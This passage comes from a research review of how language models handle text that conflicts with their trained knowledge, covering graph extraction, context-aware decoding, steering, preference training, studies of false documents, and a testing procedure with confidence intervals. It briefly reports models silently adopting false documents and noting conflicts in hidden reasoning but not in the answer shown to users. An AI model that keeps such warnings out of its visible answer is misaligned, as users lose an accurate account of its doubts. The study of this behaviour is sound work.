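3. The model should return stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function.
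4. Have a program number the events from left to right. The job is first and happiness is third, so the answer to "Did the stressful job lead to increased happiness?" is "yes".

One chain is enough to answer the questions about all six pairs. For a 20-event story, one chain replaces 190 separate questions. But one misplaced event can make several answers wrong. If the model put the job last, for example, three of the six answers would be wrong.

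Compared with direct questions, extraction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the CauseNet conflict items by 31.5 points for model-written stories and 41.1 points for web sentences. It did not lower accuracy on agreement items. But Yamin and colleagues already had the list of events, because they had built each story from it. Someone with a real report has to write the list or ask the model for one, and a model that judges a link illogical might leave out one of the linked events.

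### Why putting the story back can undo the gain

In the first version of the paper, giving GPT-4 its own graph along with the story helped on forward-order stories about random events, and usually on stories that agreed with the causal relations it learned in training. On stories that conflicted with those relations, using both did far worse than using the graph alone. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the story distracts the model in these cases.

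That may be right, but the two methods also differ in what produces the answer. With extraction alone, a program compares two positions in a list, which requires no prior knowledge about stressful jobs. With the graph and the story, the model produces the answer, so it can again reject the link as implausible. The question could therefore lead the model to answer from memory even without the story.

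In the published version, the gain also disappears on reverse-order stories. Those stories are about random events, so they conflict little with what the model remembers, but the model can still assume that whatever comes first is the cause. Asking the question again seems to bring back whichever shortcut using the graph had avoided.

A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the model the graph without the story and asking about the job and happiness. The story would be causing the errors if accuracy stayed high, and the question would be causing them if accuracy fell. Another test could replace the events with letters and ask whether A comes before C in the chain, so the model could not answer from memory. Until someone runs these tests, using a program to read the graph is safer.

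### Does extraction make the model read carefully?

Yamin and colleagues conjecture that extraction forces the model to use the whole story, but a simpler explanation is possible. The prompt requires a single chain and the conflict stories are in forward order, so a model could get every pair right by listing the events in the order the story mentions them, without working out any causes.

Reversed stories test this, because copying the order of mention would then get every pair wrong. The first version gives GPT-4o's extraction scores on conflict items in both orders:

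| Text | Forward order | Reverse order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 97.7% | 84.3% | 13.4 points |
| Web sentences | 85.7% | 53.1% | 32.6 points |

If the model copied the order on a fraction c of the pairs and read the rest equally well in both directions, the difference in accuracy between the two directions would equal c. By that estimate, GPT-4o copied the order on about 13 percent of the pairs in model-written stories and a third of those in web sentences. The estimate is too high if reversed text is also harder to read, as it probably is for the disjointed web sentences.

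It may be too low for the model-written stories, because GPT-4o often repeated earlier material in each new sentence when it wrote them backwards. In the story about bankruptcy, bad credit, rejection and anger, the last sentence mentions all four events in causal order. A model that copied the order from that sentence alone would score perfectly on a supposedly reversed story.

The first version's results on synthetic stories raise the same doubt. When the order was reversed, GPT-4's extracted graphs were no better than its direct answers, which were close to chance. In the published version, extraction worked about as well in reverse order as in forward order. The researchers had changed both the model and the way they generated the stories, so either change could explain the improvement. The newer result weakens the doubt for GPT-4o on clear synthetic text, but the doubt remains for messier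 text, where the model's forward score may depend a good deal on the order of the sentences.

Shuffling the sentences would be a better check than reversing them, since a model can't succeed on a shuffled story by reading the order of mention in either direction. The job story might begin with the lack of sleep making the woman happier, continue with her improved thinking, and only then explain that she was losing sleep because of her job:

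| Order of mention | Pairs a copying model gets right |
|---|---|
| job, sleep, happiness, thinking | 6 of 6 |
| sleep, happiness, thinking, job | 3 of 6 |
| thinking, happiness, sleep, job | 0 of 6 |

In the shuffled version, a model that copies gets every question about the job wrong. A model that returns the same chain for all three versions has probably used the causal wording.

Requiring a single chain also causes a problem because the model can't leave two events unconnected. In the earlier story where a neighbour's rooster keeps the woman awake, the job doesn't cause the lack of sleep. But if the list contains the job, the rooster and the lack of sleep, the model has to put the job somewhere in the chain. If it put the job first, the program would answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". The CauseNet test can't detect this error because its correct answer is always "yes".

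One remedy is to ask the model for separate arrows instead of a chain, allow events with no arrows, and require a quotation from the story for each arrow. The program would then answer "yes" if it could follow the arrows from the first event to the second. This format also suits branching stories, where extraction has so far helped little. But the model could leave out the arrow for an odd link, so some of the original errors might return. The remedy would need testing both on conflict items where the story supports "yes" and on those where it supports "no".

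### Marking the evidence

A user can also repeat the passages that matter, as Li and colleagues did in the METER experiment described earlier. The gains they cite, 3 percent on stated causes, 2.5 percent on interventions and 4.6 percent on counterfactuals, match the average relative improvements of the three models they tested. In percentage points, the gains are smaller:

| Model | Stated causes | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
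|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.4 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| Average | +2.4 | +1.5 | +2.2 |

A gain of two percentage points on 500 questions is ten more correct answers, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. All nine are positive, though, so a small real effect is likely.

Repeating the evidence changed the types of error more than the totals. On stated causes, Qwen3-8B chose an irrelevant fact 29 times, down from 44. But errors that swapped cause and effect rose in all nine comparisons, from 164 to 238 altogether. The saliency scores showed that the question had less influence on the chosen option once the evidence appeared twice, which may explain why the models more often missed whether it asked for a cause or an effect.

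The researchers marked the evidence by hand, and finding the right sentences is much of the work of answering. METER also leaves out causal links that models already know, so we can infer little from these gains about stories that contradict a model's memory. In the job story, the evidence would include the sentence about sleep and euphoria, which GPT-4o may already have found and rejected.

### Changing how the model picks each word

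Context-aware decoding leaves the prompt alone and changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it for summaries and for questions where a text contradicts memory. At each step, the model computes the probabilities twice, once with the text and once without it. The method then favours the words that the text has made more likely. If p₁ is a word's probability with the text and p₀ its probability without, the new score is

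p₁^(1 + α) / p₀^α

Dividing each score by their sum turns the scores back into probabilities. The strength α sets how much to exaggerate the text's effect, and setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding. According to *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), Shi and colleagues set α to 1 on tests of conflicting knowledge.

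Here is the calculation for the job and happiness, with invented probabilities and α = 1:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the story (p₀) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| With the story (p₁) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score (p₁² / p₀) | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| New probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The story had moved the model towards "yes", but not far enough. Exaggerating the movement changes the answer.

The same step can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the question is whether the job caused the lack of sleep, and the model gives "yes", the right answer, a probability of 0.99 without the story and 0.90 with it. The story has made the model slightly less sure, and the formula exaggerates that change too. "Yes" now scores 0.90² / 0.99, or 0.82, and "no" scores 0.10² / 0.01, or 1.00, so the model answers "no". *CoCoA* (2025) describes this as over-correction when text and memory agree.

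Later methods therefore try to exaggerate the text's influence only when it conflicts with the model's memory. AdaCAD (2025) sets the strength at each step by how much the model's probabilities with and without the text differ. The method in the 2024 paper on adaptive decoding detects conflict from changes in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. *CoCoA* combines three such signals. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts the conflict from the model's attention and adjusts to how severe it is.

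Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, changed what the model compares. Removing the passage also forces a change to the instruction that refers to it, so the older method mixes two effects. They separate them by running the model on two altered prompts alongside the real one. One keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction but swaps in a passage from a different question. The new score, on a logarithmic scale, is

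ℓ + γ_D(ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E(ℓ − ℓ_E)

where ℓ is the log-probability of a word under the real prompt, ℓ_D is the one under the opposite instruction and ℓ_E is the one with the wrong passage. Lee and colleagues chose strengths of 1.0 for γ_D and 0.5 for γ_E.

The instruction is weighted more heavily because exaggerating its effect does less harm. Swapping the passage changed the model's word probabilities about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But when the passage agreed with the model's memory, the instruction's effect shrank by 59 percent and the passage's by only 31 percent. So the instruction matters most when the passage conflicts with memory.

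They compared the methods on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average changes in score, in points, relative to ordinary decoding:

| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Opposite instruction only | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Two altered prompts | +7.2 | +0.8 |

Context-aware decoding still had the largest gain on conflicts, but it made 7.1 percent of the correct answers on ordinary passages wrong, compared with 3.7 percent for the new method. In the third row, exaggerating the effect of a prompt instruction to use the passage gained 5.8 points without lowering the average on ordinary passages, so the instruction alone was already moving these models in the right direction, but too weakly.

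All of these methods need the next-word probabilities at every step, which in practice usually means using an open model. Context-aware decoding runs the model on two prompts for each word, and the newest method runs it on three. These methods also treat the text as trustworthy, a limitation that *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out in four earlier methods. That is fine for an invented story but not for a document that may be wrong.

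Most of the passages in these tests state the answer, so it isn't clear how much the methods would help with causal chains. The methods can only amplify the story's effect on the model's probabilities. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.10 both with and without the job story, context-aware decoding would leave it at 0.10.

### Steering the model's activations

Someone with the weights can also change the model's internal numbers directly. Adjusting individual attention heads is one way, and activation steering is another. Bae and colleagues tried steering on small Llama 3 models that were writing Python code:

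1. Run the model on prompts with and without a conflict, and record its list of numbers at one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether the model will follow the prompt or its memory. The classifier's weights give a direction.
3. Measure how far the average list moves along that direction when a conflict is present.
4. Add that movement to the list, or subtract it, while the model answers new prompts. Subtracting it should push the model towards the prompt.

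Steering towards the prompt counted as a success when it changed an answer that hadn't been following the prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this happened in 10.5 percent of cases on one set of programming problems and 5.7 percent on another. Steering the same model towards memory worked in 26.1 and 20.0 percent of cases, respectively.

The improvement of up to 12.6 percent cited in the paper's abstract comes from a classifier trained on questions about capitals and Olympic medals and then used on code. That figure combines both directions, towards the prompt and towards memory. The rate was 9.2 percent towards the prompt alone.

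The test used invented deprecation notices for libraries that weren't out of date, and the replacement functions that some notices offered were invented too. When a function was listed as removed, an answer counted as following the prompt if it left that function out, whether or not the program worked. A real update changes arguments and behaviour as well as names, so steering could easily do worse there, and on this evidence it is more useful for research than as a fix.

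### Training the model to prefer the text

Developers can instead train the model to favour answers from the text. *Context-DPO* (2024) does this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one that follows the text and a rejected one that doesn't. For the job story, these would be "yes" and "no". The method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

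Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were originally.

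DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. This makes it simpler to run than the main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a second model to score answers and has the first model generate new ones throughout training. But DPO's result depends on the pairs. If the preferred answer always follows the text, training rewards the model for following a false document as much as a true one. Such pairs also don't train the model to ignore an irrelevant premise, which Llama got worse at after fine-tuning on counterfactuals.

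### When better answers come with weaker reading

Training a model for some other purpose can make it follow the text less. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives each word. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the questions were about scientific papers.

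To test whether the student model used the papers, the researchers changed one fact in each so that it supported a different answer, and updated any other passages that depended on that fact. They then took the questions a model had answered correctly on the original papers and measured how often it gave the same answer after the change. They call this share evidence bypass.

| Training | Right on original paper | Right on changed paper | Evidence bypass |
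|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Distillation, teacher given the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

Distillation improved the student's answers on the original papers but made the student worse at noticing when a paper had been changed. Someone who checked only the scores on the original papers would have concluded that the student now read better. When the researchers deleted the evidence needed to answer a question, the student declined to answer in 14.4 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent before distillation.

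Bypass rose by about 5 points where the untrained student only weakly preferred the original answer, and by about 20 points where its preference was strong. One would expect this pattern if distillation had made the student's memory easier to use. On an unchanged paper, memory and text usually support the same answer, so the student can match the teacher's answer using either.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues train the student on both versions of each paper, with the same question but different answers, so it can't get both right while ignoring the paper. They also penalise the student unless, for each version, it favours the matching answer by a set margin. This recovered 66 percent of the accuracy lost on changed papers and kept 85 percent of the gain on the originals, but the student remained worse on changed papers than before any distillation.

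Showing the teacher the key passage worked much better and improved on the untrained student in every column. The student never received that help, in training or in the test. Marking evidence may therefore help more when a teacher uses it to train a model than when a user repeats it in a prompt, although the two experiments used different questions. Someone has to find the key passage for every training question, which takes a lot of work but only has to be done once.

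### Comparing the remedies

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which remedy works best. Only graph extraction has direct evidence from causal stories that contradict memory, and a user can try it without access to the model's weights. Marking the evidence seems to help a little with causal questions, but METER doesn't test conflicts between story and memory.

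| Remedy | Access needed | Effect | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph extraction | Prompt, list of events, short program | GPT-4o: +31.5 and +41.1 points on conflict items | Can't leave events unconnected when it demands one chain; may copy the order of mention |
| Marking the evidence | Prompt, and someone to find the passages | Small models: +1.5 to +2.4 points on average | More answers that reverse cause and effect |
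| Context-aware decoding | Next-word probabilities, two prompts per word | +7.8 points on contradicting passages | −2.1 points on ordinary passages |
| Decoding with two altered prompts | Next-word probabilities, three prompts per word | +7.2 points on contradicting passages | Breaks 3.7% of correct answers on ordinary passages, though the average rises |
| Activation steering | Weights, conflict prompts | Llama 8B: changed 5.7% and 10.5% of code answers that hadn't followed the prompt | Unknown for working code; pushes more easily towards memory |
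| Preference training | Weights, pairs of answers | Makes the text's answer more likely relative to the rejected one | Can reward following a false document |
| Distillation with paired papers | Weights, teacher model, edited documents | +3.5 points on changed papers compared with standard distillation | −0.5 points on original papers |

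## Judging whether a given model will follow the text

The need for these remedies depends on how often the model ignores the text without them, and published rates vary widely. When Longpre and colleagues swapped a single name in a passage, models answered from memory about 47 percent of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata's summary. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used passages that argued fluently for a wrong answer, and some models kept their own answer less than 3 percent of the time. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, models received up to a hundred retrieved passages and mostly relied on them in their best-performing settings. Jeripity Venkata reports that these models answered from memory less than 3.6 percent of the time.

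Jeripity Venkata explains the spread by separating three situations: the model sees only one document, it sees the document alongside a competing source such as its own earlier answer, or the prompt tells it which source to use. A rate measured in one situation is a poor guide to the rate in the others.

The scheme is useful, but some of its figures need checking against the original papers. For example, Jeripity Venkata says Xie and colleagues found that models followed the text about 96 percent of the time. That figure matches ChatGPT's result on one set of questions, where the eight models tested ranged from 84 to 98 percent. On another set, they ranged from 55 to 97 percent.

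### How plausible and fluent the text is

Xie and colleagues asked each model a question, recorded its answer, and then contradicted that answer in two ways. First, they swapped the name, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., perhaps because the monument points to the original city. Second, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the wrong answer. Most models changed their answer far more readily when given the new passage than when given the swapped name.

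The questions in the second set needed several facts and a true-or-false answer, so they are closer to a causal story. Seven of the eight models kept their own answer more often on them. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, rose the most, from 1.7 to 44.9 percent. Part of that rise may be guesswork, since the model got only 55 percent of these questions right without a passage, and a model guessing between two answers will often give the same answer twice.

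Fouilhé and colleagues compared a one-sentence false claim with a fluent paragraph that elaborated it. All 31 models followed the text more often when given the paragraph, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because adding a similar length of unrelated text about plant cells made some models follow the false claim more often and others less, by as much as 39 points.

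A fluent passage can still make an absurd claim, so Sun and colleagues varied plausibility separately. One of their questions asks what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible false passage attributes them to the pull of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party. The prompt required the model to answer only from the passage. These are the scores of four of the smaller models:

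| Model | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% |

Every model scored lower when the passage conflicted with its memory, but two models did better with implausible passages and two did worse. The much larger GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory.

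Plausibility mattered more when the prompt told the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 then scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 percent when it was false and implausible, and 33.7 percent when it was false but plausible.

### How much text supports each answer

Xie and colleagues also varied how many passages supported each side. The table shows how often three of the models kept their own answer, leaving out responses of "uncertain":

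| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the model's answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

GPT-4 kept its answer from memory about half the time when one passage supported that answer and two contradicted it. So a model that almost always follows a single document may ignore the same document when it appears among several search results. The order of the passages can matter too. With one supporting and one contradicting passage, Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came last, while the order hardly affected GPT-4.

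The amount of argument matters as well as the number of passages. When Xie and colleagues cut the contrary passage down to a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 19 percent of the time, down from 57 percent. Cutting down the supporting passage made almost no difference, presumably because it repeated information the model had already learned. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contrary passage could help a model follow it as much as adding an explanation. The odd link in the job story appears only once and without explanation, so it does little to override what the model learned in training.

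### How firmly the model holds the belief

Jeripity Venkata used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and took the Wikipedia page views of the subject as a measure of how well models knew the fact. The false document was a single sentence. In the first test, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In the second, it had already answered the question, and the prompt then announced that a new source disagreed. The third used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence, with obscure subjects before the arrow and famous ones after it:

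| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge (all subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 71% |

Fame hardly mattered for most models until they had committed themselves to an answer. (The paper's discussion cites 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts after it had answered. The results table gives that figure for obscure facts, and 71.0 percent for famous ones.)

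A model that does not follow the sentence has not necessarily kept its own answer. In the second test, DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. The models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly beforehand, so many of the false sentences contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. In a related test, Llama followed the false sentence 83 percent of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57 percent when it had been right. GPT-5.5 followed it equally often in both cases.

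Fame is also an unreliable proxy for a model's beliefs. Fouilhé and colleagues found that how often a country's name appears in ordinary text had a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models, but not in the two largest Qwen3 models. Eliciting the belief directly avoids this problem.

### Whether the fact changes over time

Augenstein's group found that false passages persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change over time or depend on the viewpoint. This is the opposite of what one would expect, which is that models update a fact more readily if it changes often, such as the name of an office-holder. Changeability also predicted resistance more consistently than fame did.

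A possible explanation is that the training text contains several versions of a changing fact, so one more version in the prompt has less effect. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found none. But most of those questions were about films and books, and frequent edits to a film's entry don't mean that its director has changed, so the two results are compatible. Augenstein's finding is more worrying for anyone who supplies current documents to an older model, because those documents mostly concern facts that change.

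### What the task asks for

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time on the same 100 questions (last column of the table). This instruction had a larger effect than any other factor in Jeripity Venkata's experiments.

This seems to disagree with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose models did worse on conflicting passages even when told to use only the passage. The difference probably comes from the texts used. Jeripity Venkata's document was one sentence that named the answer, so the model only had to copy a name. Sun and colleagues used longer passages on disputed questions, and the model often had to paraphrase or infer. When they asked it only to copy out the sentence containing the answer, it did only slightly worse on conflicting passages.

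Stronger wording didn't reliably help either. Sun and colleagues tried weak, neutral and strong versions of their instructions. The strong version began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks rose slightly, from 45.7 percent with the weak version to 49.5 percent with the strong one, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8 percent.

### Believable false documents

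Luo and colleagues ran some of the most recent experiments, and they checked beforehand that the models knew the answers. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each false document supported the most plausible wrong option.

In one example, a young man has a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart. The false document, written like an encyclopedia article with references, recommends draining the space around the lungs and explains away the signs that don't fit.

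In a multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues compared their own documents with two older collections, one from Xie and colleagues and the other FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released in 2024. The prompt contained the document, the question and the options, and asked for a justification of two to four sentences before the answer. FaithEval has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts, according to *aiXamine* (2025). *HalluLens* (2025) describes one part with contexts that don't contain the answer, one with documents that disagree with each other, and one with contexts that contradict common sense. Luo and colleagues used the last part, on which *HalluLens* reports that models often revert to common sense.

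On every collection except FaithEval, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three models. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The new psychology documents misled the models most often, and responses to them mentioned the conflict least often.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways models go wrong. In silent adoption, the more common one, the model gives the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. In flagged adoption, which happened most with Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer. A user can at least check a flagged answer. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, but this doesn't show that flagging helps, since an obviously false document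 could lead a model to do both.

The warning also didn't always reach the user. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat programs often hide, than in the justification they gave. Claude noted it more often in its justification.

These results call for some caution. The researchers started with only 25 FaithEval items, 50 from Xie and colleagues and 25 for each of their own three subjects, then dropped any that a model couldn't reliably answer unaided. They report the rates only in charts. The prompt also didn't say which source to use, so a model that adopted the document's answer may have assumed the question was about the document.

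In a second experiment, the user made their purpose clearer by pasting in the false document and asking for help writing either personal study notes or, in the case of the stab wound, an emergency department's treatment protocol. GPT-5.4 usually did the work, and it corrected the mistake more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high, but was less likely to point out the conflict when it went ahead. The other three were about as willing to write the protocol as the notes. As a control, Luo and colleagues supplied documents supporting the right answer. The models then complied more and warned far less, though they still gave a few false warnings.

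### Why odd stories and false documents give different results

GPT-4o rejected about a third of the unusual links in stories that it had worded itself, while newer models accepted most of the false documents. Better reading by newer models may explain part of this difference, but the researchers also selected material at opposite extremes of plausibility. Yamin and colleagues kept only story links that the model itself had labelled atypical, while Luo and colleagues looked for the most believable mistake for the documents.

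An odd causal link is therefore more like the overtly false FaithEval contexts, which models tend not to follow, than like the article about the stab wound. That would explain how the same model could answer from memory when given a story but follow a false document. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested both kinds of text with the same models and instructions.

Some evidence supports it. GPT-4o called the links in the stories illogical, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on implausible passages even when told to use only the passage. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its own answer despite a fluent passage that contradicted it, and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, common-sense questions or leading questions. However, the smaller models tested by Sun and colleagues had no consistent trouble with implausible text. The false documents were also longer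 than the stories and stated their conclusion outright, while the stories often require the model to join several links.

A test could vary plausibility and leave the rest alone. Here are two versions of the middle of the job story:

- **Plausible:** Lying awake, she took up the piano again, and the playing made her happier.
- **Implausible:** Lying awake, she gathered moonlight in her bones, and the moonlight made her happier.

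The piano and moonlight versions contradict the same belief, that lost sleep doesn't make people happier, and have the same number of causal links. For each version, the tester would ask whether the lack of sleep made her happier, and then whether the job did. If implausibility causes the errors, the model should score higher on both questions in the piano version. If the model has trouble joining links, it should score lower on the job question in both versions, with little difference between them. It might even do better on the moonlight version, because it could recognise the story as a fairy tale and stop comparing it with the world.

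A convincing result would need a couple of hundred such pairs, with the tested model rating the plausibility of each version. Adding a paragraph-long version of each would show how much of the difference comes from text length.

### Accepting whatever the text says

A model that never answers from memory can have the opposite fault of following a text that is wrong. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, studied systems that look up documents before answering. In one of their examples, the retrieved document repeats the misconception that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. In a deliberately harsh test with documents of this kind, accuracy fell to 15.0 percent.

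They also altered passages in four ways, such as swapping names or changing dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0 percent of these questions correctly, and 73.5 percent when the prompt told it to follow established facts wherever the passage contradicted them. Without the passage, the model got only 44.7 percent right. Many of its errors therefore probably came from not knowing the answer, rather than from the passage overriding something it knew.

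The instruction that helped here, "override the text if it contradicts established facts", would do harm on the job story, which tests for exactly that error. No single score can measure whether a model handles conflict well, so the tester has to check both for wrongly overriding the text and for wrongly following it.

### A procedure for one model and one use

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer questions about what caused what in claimants' accident reports. The insurer wants to know what each report says, even if the account is unlikely. A test could go as follows:

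1. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same model version, prompt and reasoning setting as in the real system. If people will ask in a conversation, test in a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false sentence 94 percent of the time when the prompt merely mentioned its earlier answer, and 85 percent when that answer was part of the conversation.
2. **Start from real documents.** Augenstein's group found that artificial test data exaggerate how often models reject a text, and that real retrieved documents seldom contradict what the model knows. Edit some of the reports to create conflicts, and keep an unedited sample to see how often conflicts arise naturally.
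3. **Sort the questions.** Elicit the model's belief about each pair of events, and fill all four combinations of what memory says and what the report says. Record how plausible each report is and how many links the question spans.
4. **Add the controls** in the table below.
5. **Set the pass mark** before looking at any results.

The controls are easiest to show with the job story:

| Control | Text | Question | Right answer | Fault it reveals |
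|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing link | The story without the sentence about euphoria | According to the story, did the job make her happier? | The story doesn't say | "Yes" suggests a guess from the remaining text, "no" an answer from memory |
| General question | The full story | Do stressful jobs usually make people happier? | No | Treating one story as proof about the world |
| False document | An article claiming that lost sleep makes most people happier | Does losing sleep usually make people happier? | No, and the article is mistaken | Accepting whatever the text says |

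The first control follows *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), which pairs a context that contains the key information with one that lacks it. The model should answer from the first context and decline when given the second. The general question and the false document matter less to the insurer, unless staff will also ask the system for medical or technical facts.

Scoring stays simple if the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "the report doesn't say", and a program counts them. Language models are risky graders here because they may share the fault under test. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o, acting as grader, marked an answer wrong for repeating this advice, although the answer agreed with the passage. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance,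 compared with 0.90 between the humans. For the false documents, someone should also read the answers and record whether each mentions the conflict.

Now suppose the model answers 164 of 200 conflict questions correctly, or 82 percent. The usual 95 percent margin, which Chen and colleagues also use, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/200) = 0.053

so the true rate probably lies between about 77 and 87 percent. If the insurer had set a pass mark of 90 percent, the model fails, because the whole interval is below it.

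Suppose the model also gets 194 of 200 agreement questions right, or 97 percent. The gap is 15 points. If the two groups use different reports, its margin is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.97 × 0.03/200) = 0.058

so the gap is probably between 9 and 21 points, too large to put down to chance.

The same formula gives the number of questions to prepare. If the tester expects about 80 percent accuracy, a margin of 5 points requires 246 questions in each group, and a margin of 3 points requires 683. Running the same question five times doesn't multiply the sample by five. Luo and colleagues correctly average the repeated answers to each question before calculating the uncertainty across questions.

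Questions about the same report aren't independent either. With m questions per report and a correlation of r between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If the 200 conflict questions came from 40 reports, five from each, and r were 0.3, the factor would be 2.2 and the margin would rise from 5.3 to 7.9 points.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100 percent. If the model made no mistakes on 200 independent questions, the formula would give a margin of zero, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

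Multiplying the error rate on conflicts by how often they occur gives an estimate of their effect in daily use. If 5 percent of the insurer's questions involve a conflict and the model gets 18 percent of those wrong, conflicts cause errors in about 0.9 percent of all answers. That may be acceptable for sorting claims but not for rejecting them, since the model is most likely to get unusual accidents wrong.

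The missing-link control shows how far to trust the 82 percent. Suppose that "yes" was the right answer to all 200 conflict questions, and that the model still answers "yes" to 62 of them after the tester removes the decisive sentence from the report. Up to 62 of its 164 correct answers may have come from a tendency to answer "yes". Only the other 102, or 51 percent of the questions, clearly depended on the removed sentence.
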